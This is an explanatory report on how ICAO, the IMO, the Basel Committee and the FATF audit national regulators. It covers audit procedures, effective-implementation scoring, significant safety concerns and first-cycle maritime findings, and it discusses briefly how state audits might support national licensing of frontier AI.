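# International audits of national regulators in aviation, shipping, banking and financial crime, and their possible use for AI licensing

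## What is an international audit of a national regulator?

An international audit of a national regulator examines one state's laws, authorities and practice against standards shared with other states. An international body carries out the audit, often with experts on loan from other member governments. The auditors assess only government bodies, such as the ministry, inspectorate or banking supervisor, and do not inspect the companies those bodies regulate.

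Four bodies run international audits of national regulators: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for bank regulation, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Depending on the body, the exercise is called an audit, a jurisdictional assessment or a mutual evaluation, but the term "state audit" fits all three.

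### Shared standards, national licences

An airliner on a long route may cross half a dozen countries in a day, and it would be impractical for each country to examine the pilots and test the aircraft again. Governments addressed this problem in the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty that established ICAO. Under Articles 29 and 31, an aircraft on an international flight must carry crew licences and a certificate of airworthiness, which the state of registration issues or accepts as valid (ICAO, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 2000). Other states then rely on these documents. According to ICAO's *Personnel Licensing FAQ*, they recognise a pilot's licence if it meets or exceeds the shared standard and the pilot uses it on an aircraft registered in the state that issued or validated it. A licence below that standard is valid only in the issuing state's airspace, unless another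 state chooses to accept it.

States issue pilots' licences to a common standard set by ICAO. There is no international pilot's licence, although many people believe there is. ICAO "does not issue any licences", and it describes the implementation of its standards as "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities".

ICAO leaves this work to states for practical as well as political reasons. The work requires powers to refuse permits, enter hangars, ground aircraft and take operators to court, which come from national law. Countries also organise their administrations differently. The rules for IMO audits, revised in December 2025, allow for "different and equally valid ways" of meeting the same obligation (IMO, 2025).

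Every government depends on work by foreign regulators that it cannot see. A country that lets a foreign airliner land is trusting another country's inspectors. Shipping has much the same problem, and according to the IMO resolution, states get the full benefit of a safety treaty only when all the parties carry it out. With money laundering, one weak country can undermine its neighbours' efforts, because the money goes where controls are poor. In FATF's *Mandate* (2019), ministers warned that "lax laws or weak oversight in some countries" help those who finance weapons of mass destruction. Banking adds a commercial motive. Capital rules make a bank fund itself partly with its owners' money, which absorbs losses, and a government that enforces these rules leniently may give its own banks an advantage over foreign competitors. One purpose of monitoring under the Basel Committee's *Charter*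 is therefore a "level playing field" among internationally active banks.

Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires a state that cannot comply with an ICAO Standard to notify ICAO's Council. This notice is called a declared difference. Deviation is a broader term for any departure of national rules or practice from a shared standard, deliberate or not. An authority that has stopped inspecting airlines because it lacks staff may not realise that it has deviated from a standard, or may prefer not to report it. Self-reporting will miss both cases, which is much of the reason for sending auditors.

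### An aircraft, an airline and an authority

Suppose a traveller wants to know whether a flight is safe. An engineer can check the aircraft for worn parts and its maintenance log for gaps, but will learn only about that aircraft. An inspector from the national aviation authority can examine the airline's training, maintenance arrangements and operating procedures to help decide whether it should keep its certificate.

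ICAO's auditors examine the authority that issued the airline's certificate. They check whether the law lets the authority ground an airline and whether it employs enough qualified inspectors. They also check whether the authority inspected the airline before certifying it, has been back since, and made sure that the airline corrected any faults. The audits "do not cover airlines, airports or other industry operators", according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

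The audit result does not show whether a particular airline is safe, because a careful airline can operate under a weak authority and a capable authority can overlook a careless airline. ICAO issues a significant safety concern when a state's failure to oversee an activity poses an immediate risk, but even this warning does not necessarily mean that a particular aircraft or airport has a fault. ICAO refers people with questions about individual airlines to the travel advisories of national or regional authorities.

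A large advantage of auditing states is that there are few of them. In the audit cycle that ended in 2010, ICAO required every member state to host at least one audit, which came to about forty audits a year. A similar effort could not cover the world's airlines and airports. But the auditors reach a bad airline only indirectly, through a national authority that should already have caught it.

### Rules, practice and results

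A state audit can assess the text of the rules, the capacity and practice of the authority, or the results. In aviation, the text might be a law that requires regular inspections of airlines. Capacity and practice are whether the authority has the inspectors it needs and whether they carry out the inspections, and the intended result is safer flights. Evidence is harder to obtain at each step. Auditors can read a statute at their desks, but they have to visit the authority to find out how it works. Even good results are hard to attribute to the regulator, because a country with few accidents may have been lucky.

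Under the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), assessors compare the text of national banking regulations with the Basel standards line by line, but do not assess how effective supervision is. They use data from a sample of banks to estimate how much each deviation matters for financial stability and fair competition. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess supervisory practice in a separate programme.

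ICAO audits both a state's written rules and its practice, dividing the oversight system into eight "critical elements". Five cover what the state must establish, such as legislation, an authority, qualified inspectors and written procedures. The other three cover what the state does with them: issuing licences and certificates, supervising the holders afterwards (which ICAO calls "surveillance") and getting safety problems resolved.

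The IMO's audits also fall in this middle region. Its auditors check whether the state has the necessary legislation, and then how it administers and enforces that legislation. Maritime administrations may delegate the survey and certification of ships to outside bodies, known as recognised organisations, so the auditors also check how the state oversees them.

The FATF goes furthest in assessing results. It assesses both technical compliance, meaning whether the required laws and powers exist, and effectiveness, meaning whether they achieve the intended results. Technical compliance used to be its main concern, but experience showed that having laws on the books was not enough, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, and effectiveness is now the main component. The burden is on the country to provide evidence that its measures work.

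### The four bodies

ICAO's standards for civil aviation range from pilots' licences to accident investigation. They bind its 193 member states, subject to a duty to notify ICAO of any differences in their own practice. ICAO also issues Recommended Practices, which states promise only to try to follow. It launched its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in January 1999 because of widespread concern about the quality of aviation oversight. The first audits covered three of the Convention's technical annexes, and in 2005 ICAO extended them to all the annexes with safety provisions. By January 2025 ICAO had carried out audits or related activities in 187 states, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic.

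The IMO audits states against its treaties on ship safety and pollution from ships. The audits cover six areas, including safety of life at sea, the training of seafarers and the prevention of collisions. Auditors hold a state only to the treaties in force for it. A state may have duties towards ships that fly its flag, towards foreign ships in its ports, and along its coast. The audits began in 2006 as a voluntary scheme and became a treaty obligation in January 2016, according to IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*. The first mandatory cycle is now complete and covered 168 states, or 94% of the membership (IMO, 2026). The second cycle will start in July 2027.

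The Basel Committee brings together central banks and banking supervisors. It is not based on a treaty, and under the Basel Committee charter its decisions "do not have legal force". Members commit to putting the Committee's standards into domestic law by agreed dates and to undergoing reviews. The standards are minimums, so a country may set stricter rules. The Committee set up its assessment programme in 2012, after the global financial crisis, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP* page. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* cover 28 jurisdictions with 90% of the world's banking assets. The assessors treat the European Union as a single case.

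The FATF is an intergovernmental body founded in 1989 by ministers of its member jurisdictions. Its forty Recommendations cover the laws and institutions a country needs to prevent, detect and punish money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. The Recommendations also rest on political commitment. The FATF's mandate expressly creates no legal rights or obligations, but members promise to implement the Recommendations in full and to accept evaluation by their peers. These evaluations began in the early 1990s. Regional bodies modelled on the FATF evaluate their own members by the same method. Through this network, more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the Recommendations, by the FATF's count.

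State audits evidently do not require binding law, since two of the four bodies audit states against standards that no treaty obliges those states to follow.

### How an audit runs

The audits all follow a similar sequence of preparation, a visit, a report, a corrective action plan and follow-up. The steps are clearest in the version of the IMO's procedure that will govern its second audit cycle.

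The IMO Secretary-General gives a state at least 18 months' notice of its audit, and the two sides must sign a memorandum setting the scope before the audit can go ahead. The state fills in a questionnaire about its administration, compares its legislation with a list of treaty obligations, and updates both at least six months before the auditors arrive. The other bodies also make the state do much of the early work. Basel assessments start from the jurisdiction's self-assessment. Before visiting a country, FATF assessors spend about four months analysing its laws and then decide which risks to focus on during the visit.

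An IMO visit opens with a meeting to confirm the timetable. The auditors then interview staff, read documents and watch selected activities, guided by an official from the relevant department. If they suspect a shortcoming, they discuss it with the responsible official immediately. The shortcoming becomes a "finding" when objective evidence indicates that the state does not meet a mandatory requirement. A shortfall against a non-mandatory provision is only an "observation". The auditors present findings and observations at the closing meeting, so that the authorities can start on remedies before the report is final. The Basel programme needs fewer of these steps because it assesses the text of regulations. Its assessors review the rules and then discuss their findings with the authorities.

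The auditors then write a draft report, on which the state can comment. IMO auditors write an interim report and later a final one, and attach any unresolved disagreement. The FATF's assessors present their draft to the plenary meeting of its members, and publication usually follows about two months after approval. In the Basel process, the jurisdiction can amend its regulations until a cut-off date roughly three months before publication, so it can remove a deviation during the assessment. A Basel assessment takes about a year from start to publication, and a FATF evaluation takes up to 18 months.

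A corrective action plan is the state's own written, dated plan for fixing the problems the audit found. An IMO member has 90 days after receiving the agreed interim report to submit a plan with start and completion dates for each action, and should finish the work within three years of the audit. ICAO also uses corrective action plans and checks states' progress against them. The Basel Committee and the FATF have a looser equivalent, in which they expect the authorities to address the shortcomings in the report and account for their progress afterwards.

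Auditors then follow up to check whether the state has fixed the problems they found. The IMO normally does this by reviewing documents within three to four years of the audit, and can send a team if the documents do not settle the matter. ICAO also uses both methods. Its off-site checks mostly cover what a state has established, such as a new statute, because it can review that remotely. It generally has to visit to find out whether inspectors now carry out their inspections.

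Under a fixed audit cycle, a regulator can deteriorate between visits. Since January 2013, ICAO has therefore supplemented its audits with continuous monitoring, in which states supply information through an online platform and ICAO uses it to decide where to look next. The IMO is introducing a similar system for its second cycle, in which up to nine years may pass between audits of the same state.

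### The interest for AI licensing

Some people who worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, want states to adopt licensing regimes for it. These laws would forbid developing or releasing such models without a permit, and an authority would grant, supervise and withdraw the permits. National licensing would face the same difficulty that aviation faced in 1944. People can use a model far from the country where a company built it, and harm from its misuse can cross borders. A government with strict rules would still depend on other governments to be diligent, and might fear losing its developers to a laxer country.

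State audits could check that diligence without putting international inspectors in every AI company. Governments may well resist giving foreign inspectors access to valuable models and the computers that run them. Auditing the licensing authority would be less intrusive. Auditors would look for evidence that the law requires a permit, that the authority's staff can judge a developer's safety claims, and that they keep checking after granting the permit. Some researchers have proposed an International AI Organization to do this, modelled on ICAO and the other existing programmes.

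## How does ICAO audit aviation regulators, and what has it found?

ICAO's first audits covered Annexes 1, 6 and 8, which deal with personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. In 2005, ICAO widened the scope to include airports, air traffic services and accident investigation, among other subjects.

### From a fixed cycle to continuous monitoring

Until the end of 2010, ICAO audited its members on a six-year cycle and asked each one the same 900 or so questions. A country with a strong authority got as much attention as one that was struggling. *A New Approach* (Donoghue, 2010) quotes Henry Gourdji, then chief of ICAO's audit section, as saying "our hands were tied". After an audit, ICAO could not go back for six years, even if it had the staff. The cycle left little room to concentrate on the countries that most alarmed ICAO, which had low audit scores, many accidents and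 fast-growing traffic.

Continuous monitoring replaced the cycle in January 2013. ICAO now plans each year's work according to risk, weighing a state's earlier results, the amount of aviation it oversees and its progress in correcting faults. It can choose a full audit, an audit of a few subjects, a visit to confirm that a state has corrected earlier faults, or a check of documents at headquarters. Some governments had objected that two years was too little time to prepare for the change and suggested up to six, but ICAO kept to its timetable.

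ICAO chooses which states to audit by risk, so some wait a long time. Of the 187 states audited since 1999, only 159 had received an audit or other check under continuous monitoring by the end of 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. For the other 28, any score is based on evidence that is about ten years old or older. ICAO has never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen. Serkan Simitcioglu, who now runs the programme, raised the problem of old results in its newsletter, *Insight* (2026), and saw a clear need to explore time limits for them. ICAO has made no formal decision.

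### Eight elements, eight areas and 790 questions

An airline that applies for a certificate will meet, or depend on, all eight of ICAO's critical elements:

1. Primary legislation: an aviation law gives the authority its powers, including access to aircraft, premises and records.
2. Operating regulations: detailed national rules carry out the standards in the annexes.
3. State system: an authority exists, with defined duties, money and enough staff.
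4. Qualified personnel: inspectors meet minimum qualifications and receive training, both at the start and later.
5. Guidance and tools: inspectors have written procedures, equipment and current safety information.
6. Licensing and certification: the authority checks that applicants meet the rules before they may operate.
7. Surveillance: the authority keeps inspecting the holders of licences and certificates.
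8. Resolution of safety issues: the authority makes sure that holders correct faults in good time, and uses penalties if it has to.

ICAO calls the first five "establishment" elements and the last three "implementation" elements.

The programme also divides its audits by subject into eight areas: legislation, the organisation of the authority, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services, and aerodromes. Auditors work from a list of protocol questions, each of which belongs to one element and one area. For example, a question about whether the authority has a programme for inspecting its airlines would belong to the surveillance element and the aircraft operations area. ICAO can therefore calculate results by element or by area. It might find that a state supervises its airlines well and its airports badly.

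The 2020 edition, which auditors used for the 2022–2024 results, has 790 questions. A 2024 edition applies to audits that start after 1 July 2025. It adds questions about safety management, meaning the systems governments and aviation companies use to look for hazards and reduce them before an accident happens. These systems are hard to audit because a company can have an impressive safety manual that nobody uses, and its regulator can approve the manual without noticing. ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether a process is in use or has only been documented. Audits have included the questions on companies' safety management systems only since 1 August 2026.

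### From an unsatisfactory answer to a closed finding

ICAO marks each applicable question "satisfactory" or "not satisfactory". The state must supply evidence of compliance, and ICAO issues a finding if it cannot obtain enough, so an authority that inspects its airlines but keeps no record of the inspections can receive a finding. ICAO can also issue a finding when a state departs from the Convention or ICAO's standards, or fails to apply ICAO guidance or the generally used safety practices that support those standards.

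Suppose auditors ask to see an authority's inspection programme for its ten airlines. The programme covers only seven, and the authority has no system for recording whether airlines corrected the faults inspectors found. The auditors mark the question "not satisfactory" and write one finding that describes both deficiencies.

The state has 45 days after receiving the draft report to comment, according to ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025). It then enters a corrective action plan on ICAO's online platform, and ICAO judges whether the plan would solve the problem. When the state reports that it has carried out the plan, it uploads evidence, which ICAO checks at headquarters or on a visit. ICAO closes the finding only when the state has resolved every deficiency in it. In the example, the finding would stay open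 and the mark would stay the same until the authority had extended the programme to all ten airlines and had a working system for tracking faults.

In 2025 ICAO identified 2,862 findings and closed 985. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* puts the number of audits that year at 15, or about 190 findings per audit if the audits produced nearly all of them. A closed finding may come from an audit several years earlier, so the two totals do not show what share of the new problems states fixed.

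### The score and what it hides

ICAO summarises the answers in a percentage called effective implementation (EI):

EI = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

Some questions do not apply to every state. A country that builds no aircraft, for instance, can leave out those on aircraft design and manufacture. If 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a state and ICAO marks 490 of the other 700 as satisfactory, the state's EI is 490 ÷ 700, or 70%, and it has 210 findings to resolve. If a later visit closes 35 of them, the score rises to 525 ÷ 700, or 75%, without a new audit. South Africa's score rose in this way from 91.23% after a full audit in 2023 to a preliminary 95.12% after a validation visit in April 2026, according to the law firm Deneys.

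Every question has the same weight. In the imaginary state, an incomplete training record and a failure to inspect airlines would each cost one seven-hundredth of the total, or about 0.14 percentage points. Two states with the same score can therefore be in very different condition. Suppose that 450 of the 700 questions concern establishment and 250 concern implementation:

| | Establishment (450 questions) | Implementation (250 questions) | Overall EI |
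|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 315 satisfactory (70%) | 175 satisfactory (70%) | 70% |
| State B | 390 satisfactory (87%) | 100 satisfactory (40%) | 70% |

State B has good laws and manuals but does little to implement them. The overall score does not show this, so ICAO, on the advice of a group of experts, added two narrower scores that use the same formula. One covers only the implementation elements, and would be 70% for State A and 40% for State B. The other covers "priority" questions, which concern matters that significantly affect the safety of operations. ICAO advises a state that scores low on the priority questions to act urgently, because a low score can indicate a higher risk of a significant safety concern.

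These additions help, but some problems remain. A state that has almost finished training its inspectors gets the same mark for that question as one that has not started. ICAO also recalculates scores when it revises the questions, so a state's EI can change even when its inspectorate has not.

### Significant safety concerns

A low effective implementation (EI) score does not necessarily indicate an emergency, since it may reflect hundreds of small faults. ICAO uses a separate category, the significant safety concern (SSC), for emergencies. An SSC exists when a state allows the holder of an authorisation or approval to keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements in national rules and ICAO standards, creating an immediate risk to international civil aviation.

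ICAO raises a significant safety concern (SSC), rather than only an ordinary finding, when someone is already operating under a defective approval. An authority without an adequate procedure for certifying airlines would receive a finding. If it has used an inadequate procedure to certify an airline that lacks the required maintenance arrangements, and that airline is carrying passengers abroad, ICAO may have grounds for an SSC. ICAO gives the technical details of an SSC to all member states, which can then decide whether to restrict flights.

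ICAO can identify an SSC without visiting a country. It can send a mandatory information request, a formal demand for documents, and a state that answers late or incompletely may receive a finding or an SSC. ICAO handled such a request to Russia between April and June 2022. Rus Tourism News reported that an ICAO bulletin dated 15 June described an unresolved safety problem with Russian aircraft that appeared on the civil registers of more than one country. The state of registration is supposed to certify that an aircraft is airworthy, so double registration put the validity of the certificates in doubt. The Russian side dismissed any safety concern. Aviation Week's *ICAO Places Red Flag On Russia’s Ability To Oversee Commercial Fleet* confirms that ICAO issued an SSC over Russia's oversight of commercial aircraft.

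Significant safety concerns (SSCs) are rare compared with ordinary findings. ICAO (2025) reported to its Assembly that 11 new SSCs were raised and five resolved between 2022 and 2024. At the end of 2024, nine remained open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. One had been open since 2018, even though ICAO classes SSCs as immediate risks.

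The list has changed since then. ICAO identified one more SSC in 2025 but did not name the state in its annual report. In August, ATC News' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026) reported that Zimbabwe had resolved its SSC, which concerned air navigation services.

### The results for 2022–2024

The average EI of the 159 states with results under continuous monitoring was 68.67% at the end of 2024, up from 62.47% ten years earlier. ICAO's Assembly paper gives 67.71% for the same date, and neither document explains the difference. Both give the same scores for the weakest elements and areas, so the difference hardly affects the comparisons that follow. Scores vary widely among states, and 86 have an EI of 75% or higher, according to an ICAO summary sheet.

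The averages for the eight elements, from ICAO, show where the weaknesses are:

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| 2. Operating regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| 3. State system | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
| 4. Qualified personnel | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
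| 7. Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

States do much better at writing aviation law (78.3%) and issuing licences (74.0%) than at supervising licence holders (63.1%) or getting safety problems fixed (57.1%). The gap has grown over the ten years, with the five establishment elements rising by an average of 9.6 points and the three implementation elements by only 3.7.

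Part of the reason is surely that a parliament can pass an aviation law once, while an authority has to find inspectors and travel money for surveillance every year. Licence applicants also press the authority for an answer, whereas nobody presses it for an inspection. But the figures may slightly overstate the difference. ICAO generally has to visit a state to confirm that inspections take place, so some states may have improved their supervision but not yet been visited.

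ICAO adopted provisions on managing air traffic controllers' fatigue in 2016, and they became applicable in 2020. By the end of 2024, 52% of states had set limits of the kind the provisions require, but only 30% could show that they had a way to monitor compliance.

Western and Central Africa scores almost as high as Europe and the North Atlantic on primary legislation, with an average of 82.6% against 84.5%, but much lower on surveillance (48.5% against 76.8%) and the resolution of safety issues (35.7% against 70.5%). Not every region improved over the decade. In the region that covers North America, Central America and the Caribbean, the average for resolving safety issues fell from 64.0% to 56.6%.

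Among the audit areas, airworthiness has the highest average (82.5%) and accident investigation the lowest (56.1%). Air navigation services and aerodromes both average 66.4%. ICAO points out that these three weaker areas joined the programme only in 2005, six years after airworthiness. Accident investigation is weak partly because only 44% of states have an independent investigation authority, with unrestricted access to the evidence and no outside instructions. Without that independence, an aviation authority or a court could influence an inquiry that should examine the aviation authority's own mistakes.

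### Inspectors, certificates and enforcement

ICAO describes staff shortages as the main obstacle to effective oversight. About 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, who can often earn more in the industry they would be inspecting. In 35% of states, the authorities have no effective way to secure enough money. Staff shortages are more common in airport oversight, where 63% of states have not given the regulator enough staff to carry out its functions.

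Regulators need to train inspectors as well as hire them. More than 55% of states have not fully carried out training plans for the staff who oversee airline operations. Only 40% have a proper training programme for airworthiness inspectors, and ICAO saw no significant improvement there over the previous three years. An authority without trained inspectors may have the legal power to refuse an airline a certificate but lack anyone who can judge whether it should.

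Many states have weaknesses in the checks they make before an airline starts to fly. Nearly 30% lack detailed procedures to ensure that an airline has implemented all the regulations before it receives its certificate. A third have not ensured that airlines have proper systems for controlling their flights, including for assessing the risk of flying over or near conflict zones. Half have no effective process for approving the training courses that lead to a first licence for pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

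States also commonly delegate part of the licensing work, designating examiners to conduct flight tests and doctors to carry out medical examinations. Most states have no effective system for supervising the flight and practical tests, so a licence from one of them may depend on the judgment of an examiner whose work the authority has hardly observed. About 45% of states do not effectively supervise the doctors.

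When an airline flies aircraft registered in another country, Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention allows the state of registration to transfer some of its duties to the airline's home state. Most states that have ratified this provision have not adapted their laws to it or do not meet its minimum requirements. ICAO warns that this leaves it unclear which state is responsible for oversight.

The gaps are larger after certification. About 45% of states have not finished setting up a comprehensive programme for checking that airlines still comply with the rules, and around 60% have not done so for aerodromes. ICAO fails states with a partial programme as well as those with none, so some of the 45% may still inspect airlines.

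Enforcement is weaker still in some areas. About 40% of states have no working procedure for escalating penalties, such as fines, restrictions and suspensions, against airlines that do not correct faults in time. Almost 60% have no process for acting against aerodrome operators that do the same. In air navigation, 49% of states lack real authority to get safety problems resolved. In 46% of states, the authority has no documented process for responding with a special evaluation or restrictions when an airline's data on the reliability of its aircraft and components show that safety is getting worse. The figure was 49% three years earlier.

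ICAO also found that, as a side effect of its own audit method, authorities that oversee air navigation often write guidance for their inspectors that copies the protocol questions instead of explaining what to verify and how. This guidance might satisfy an auditor who is looking for documents, but it is of little use to an inspector at a control tower, who needs to know which records to open and how to recognize a bad one.

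### Declared differences

A state may depart from an ICAO standard without breaking the Chicago Convention if it immediately declares the difference under Article 38. It may do this because it cannot comply or because it considers a different rule necessary, and it does not need ICAO's permission in either case. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that does not intend to change its own rules must give notice within 60 days of the amendment's adoption. ICAO's Council then informs the other states.

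The arrangement keeps countries with unusual circumstances in the system and warns others about the differences. It works only if states identify their differences and report them to ICAO. Just over 60% of audited states have an effective system for doing so, a slight improvement on the previous three years. The rest may be departing from standards in ways that other governments cannot see.

Besides notifying ICAO, each state is required by Annex 15 to publish its significant differences in its Aeronautical Information Publication, the official handbook that pilots and airlines consult before flying there. According to ICAO, 80% of states have difficulty identifying and publishing these differences. A foreign crew may therefore have no warning that a country's procedures or facilities differ from the international standard.

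Many of these deviations are probably not deliberate. To declare a difference, an official has to understand the ICAO provision, know the national rule and what happens in practice, and judge whether they match the provision. Authorities that are short of inspectors are often short of people who can do this too. A state can also fall behind the standards by doing nothing, because ICAO keeps amending the annexes. About a third of member states lack comprehensive procedures for updating their laws or regulations in time. Borrowing another country's regulations can raise a state's score, but 35% of the states that have done so have no comprehensive process for keeping the borrowed text current.

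National authorities can also exempt a particular company from one of their own rules. An exemption may be reasonable if the company can reach the same level of safety by other means. ICAO found problems with how 35% of states grant exemptions, often because they lack criteria, do not properly review the risk assessment or attach no conditions.

To make reporting easier, ICAO provides an online tool in which states compare their rules with each annex and file the differences. In 2022–2024, 43% of states used it. ICAO does not verify what states enter in the reporting parts of its platform, and a blank entry may mean either that the state complies or that nobody there has checked.

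## How does the IMO audit maritime administrations, and what has it found?

### Flag, port and coast

Under the shipping treaties, a government's duties depend on whose ship is involved and where the ship is, so the IMO audits a state in up to three roles.

As a flag state, a country is responsible for the ships on its register, wherever they sail. It surveys them or authorises a recognised organisation to do so, issues their certificates and investigates serious accidents. As a port state, it inspects foreign ships that call at its ports and can detain dangerous ones. It must also ensure that its ports can receive the oily waste and garbage that ships are not allowed to dump at sea. As a coastal state, it has duties in the waters off its shore, such as search and rescue and warning ships of hazards.

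Most landlocked countries have little to do in the third role, but the IMO still audits them. Mongolia, which has no coast but registers ships, is due for an audit in 2028.

The audit standard is the IMO Instruments Implementation Code, which sets out what a government needs to carry out IMO treaties, much as ICAO's eight critical elements do for aviation. The technical rules, such as those on hulls and lifeboats, are in the treaties themselves. Part 1 applies to every state and covers general matters such as legislation, strategy and record-keeping. The other three parts deal with flag, coastal and port states. Where several ministries or agencies share the work, the auditors check whether each one's tasks are clearly defined.

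Before an audit, states compare their legislation with the IMO's list of treaty obligations, which the IMO updates about every two years. For each obligation, the state notes which national law applies and which office is responsible.

### From a voluntary scheme to a treaty duty

The audits were voluntary for their first ten years. In one review during that period, the IMO examined the results of 59 audits. Governments that volunteer are a poor sample, because those that expect a bad result have a reason not to volunteer.

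The IMO's members made the audits compulsory by amending eight treaties in 2013 and 2014, according to *IMSAS Continuous Monitoring Mechanism (ICMM)* (2026), an IMO guide to the scheme's second cycle. The amended treaties provide for periodic audits of every party against the Code. Each party must facilitate its audit and carry out a programme of actions to address the findings.

The first compulsory audits took place in February 2016. The audit cycle was due to end in December 2025 but ran until June 2026, according to *IMO Sub Committee on Implementation of IMO Instruments* (2026), an account of the subcommittee's July meeting by InterManager, a ship managers' association. The IMO relied on hundreds of auditors nominated by governments for the cycle's 168 audits.

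### Findings, observations and root causes

The Code contains requirements, which can lead to findings, and recommendations, which can lead only to observations. The state must plan how to deal with its findings, but can choose whether to include the observations in the plan. In the second cycle, however, the IMO will count unresolved observations as well as findings when it decides which states to audit first.

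IMO's *Analysis of the first consolidated audit summary report* counts 267 findings but only 21 observations in the first 18 compulsory audits, all from 2016. That is about 15 findings per audit, against perhaps 190 in a recent ICAO audit. ICAO's totals are bound to be large because it writes a finding for each failed question on its long list, so the difference doesn't show that shipping is better regulated than aviation.

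For each shortcoming, the state fills in a form that names one or more root causes and lists the actions the state will take to address both the shortcoming and its causes. The auditors review the form. The IMO's procedures define a corrective action as one that eliminates "the cause of a finding", so fixing the shortcoming alone is not enough.

Suppose auditors record a finding that a state has not sent the IMO a report due under the treaty on seafarers' training. The ministry then finds that no official was responsible for treaty reports and that it had no written procedure for them. If it only sent the overdue report, it would probably miss the next deadline too. Its corrective action plan therefore sets dates for sending the report, making a named post responsible for treaty reports and writing the procedure. When the auditors follow up three or four years later, they look for evidence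 that the new arrangements work before signing off the finding.

A shortcoming often has several causes. The 18 audits of 2016 produced 748 root causes, or about 2.6 for each finding or observation.

The audited state identifies the root causes of its own shortcomings, which makes sense because its officials know the ministry better than the auditors do. But officials may also prefer causes that are easier to admit, such as a shortage of money rather than years of neglect. The IMO's statistics on root causes are therefore best read as governments' own explanations of why they fell short, which auditors have reviewed.

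### What the first cycle found

The IMO's secretariat gathers the findings, causes and corrective actions from a batch of audits into an anonymous summary report, then analyses several of these reports together. IMO's *Analysis of consolidated audit summary reports (CASR)* describes an analysis of six reports, which covered 82 audits from 2016 to 2022. The IMO's safety and environment committees had both endorsed the outcome by April 2025. In July 2026 the Sub-Committee on Implementation of IMO Instruments discussed a larger analysis of nine reports, covering 112 audits from 2016 to 2024, or two-thirds of the first cycle.

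Both analyses sorted the recurring shortcomings into five main areas and the root causes into four. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be, because the second draws on all the reports up to 2024 and so largely overlaps with the first.

The *III 12 Summary Report* (2026) by Bureau Veritas, a company that surveys and certifies ships, gives the results of the larger analysis. The five areas are implementation, enforcement, improvement (whether a state reviews its own performance and acts on the results), strategy, and delegation of authority (how it authorises and oversees recognised organisations). Implementation and enforcement account for the largest share of the shortcomings across all three of a state's roles.

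Three sets of treaty provisions come up most often:

- Article I of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), on the parties' general obligations
- Article 1 of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, which does the same job there
- the duties to send information to the IMO under the treaty on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping (STCW)

The first two are articles in which governments promise to give effect to the treaty, including by passing the necessary laws, and they contain no technical rules. When auditors cite them, national legislation generally omits some or all of the treaty's requirements. In such a country an official may find a serious fault on a ship and have no legal basis for penalising its owner.

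This result is surprising because in aviation, states score highest on primary legislation. The two results are not directly comparable, since the IMO's analysis ranks provisions by how often auditors cite them, while ICAO calculates the share of questions that states pass. Still, the shipping treaties change often, and a country that needs a new law or regulation for each amendment can easily fall behind.

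Bureau Veritas attributes 52% of the enforcement shortcomings to a lack of enforcement measures, 17.4% to ineffective control and monitoring programmes, and 14.2% to a lack of qualified and trained staff. ICAO describes staffing as the main obstacle to effective oversight in aviation, but in shipping many states seem to fail at an earlier point, before the number of inspectors matters much.

The root causes fall into four groups, each with one prominent cause:

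| Group of root causes | Prominent cause | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and procedures | No policy | 60.1% |
| Legislation | No national provisions | 54.5% |
| Implementation | Lack of technical capability | 47.5% |
| Management | Lack of resources | 33.3% |

The percentages add up to far more than 100, so they are apparently shares within each group. They do not show, for instance, that missing policies cause more shortcomings than missing laws.

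On this evidence, some of the remedies should be fairly cheap, because a ministry can write a policy without hiring surveyors. But its officials may not know the policy is needed. The IMO also found that officials did not always know or understand the requirements, and that national bodies with maritime duties coordinated poorly. Several countries had no overall maritime strategy, which made these problems worse.

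The IMO also uses the analyses to examine its own rules, since a rule that many states break may be a bad one. The Sub-Committee considered whether to formally review the STCW regulation on fitness for duty, which is meant to keep exhausted seafarers off watch. It concluded that the regulation did not meet the criteria for a review and referred it to the committee that organises technical assistance. States also need help with a SOLAS regulation on the continuous synopsis record, a running history of each ship's flag and ownership.

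Other evidence from the July 2026 meeting suggests that many states do their duties poorly. Reviewers assessed 59 accident investigation reports that states had submitted, and only 34 met the quality criteria. In the latest figures on waste facilities in ports, port states had replied to five of 13 complaints (38%), down from 79% previously.

After the first cycle of audits, some states made good progress with their corrective action plans, but the IMO concedes that the number of shortcomings effectively closed "remained limited". This is perhaps the cycle's most worrying result, because the IMO calls corrective action the ultimate objective of the process. Some states did not report on their progress, and the scheme had no structured way of dealing with them.

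### Clauses left to the administration

Auditors have particular difficulty with treaty clauses that set no measurable requirement. These clauses require only that equipment or arrangements be "to the satisfaction of the Administration", meaning the flag state's government.

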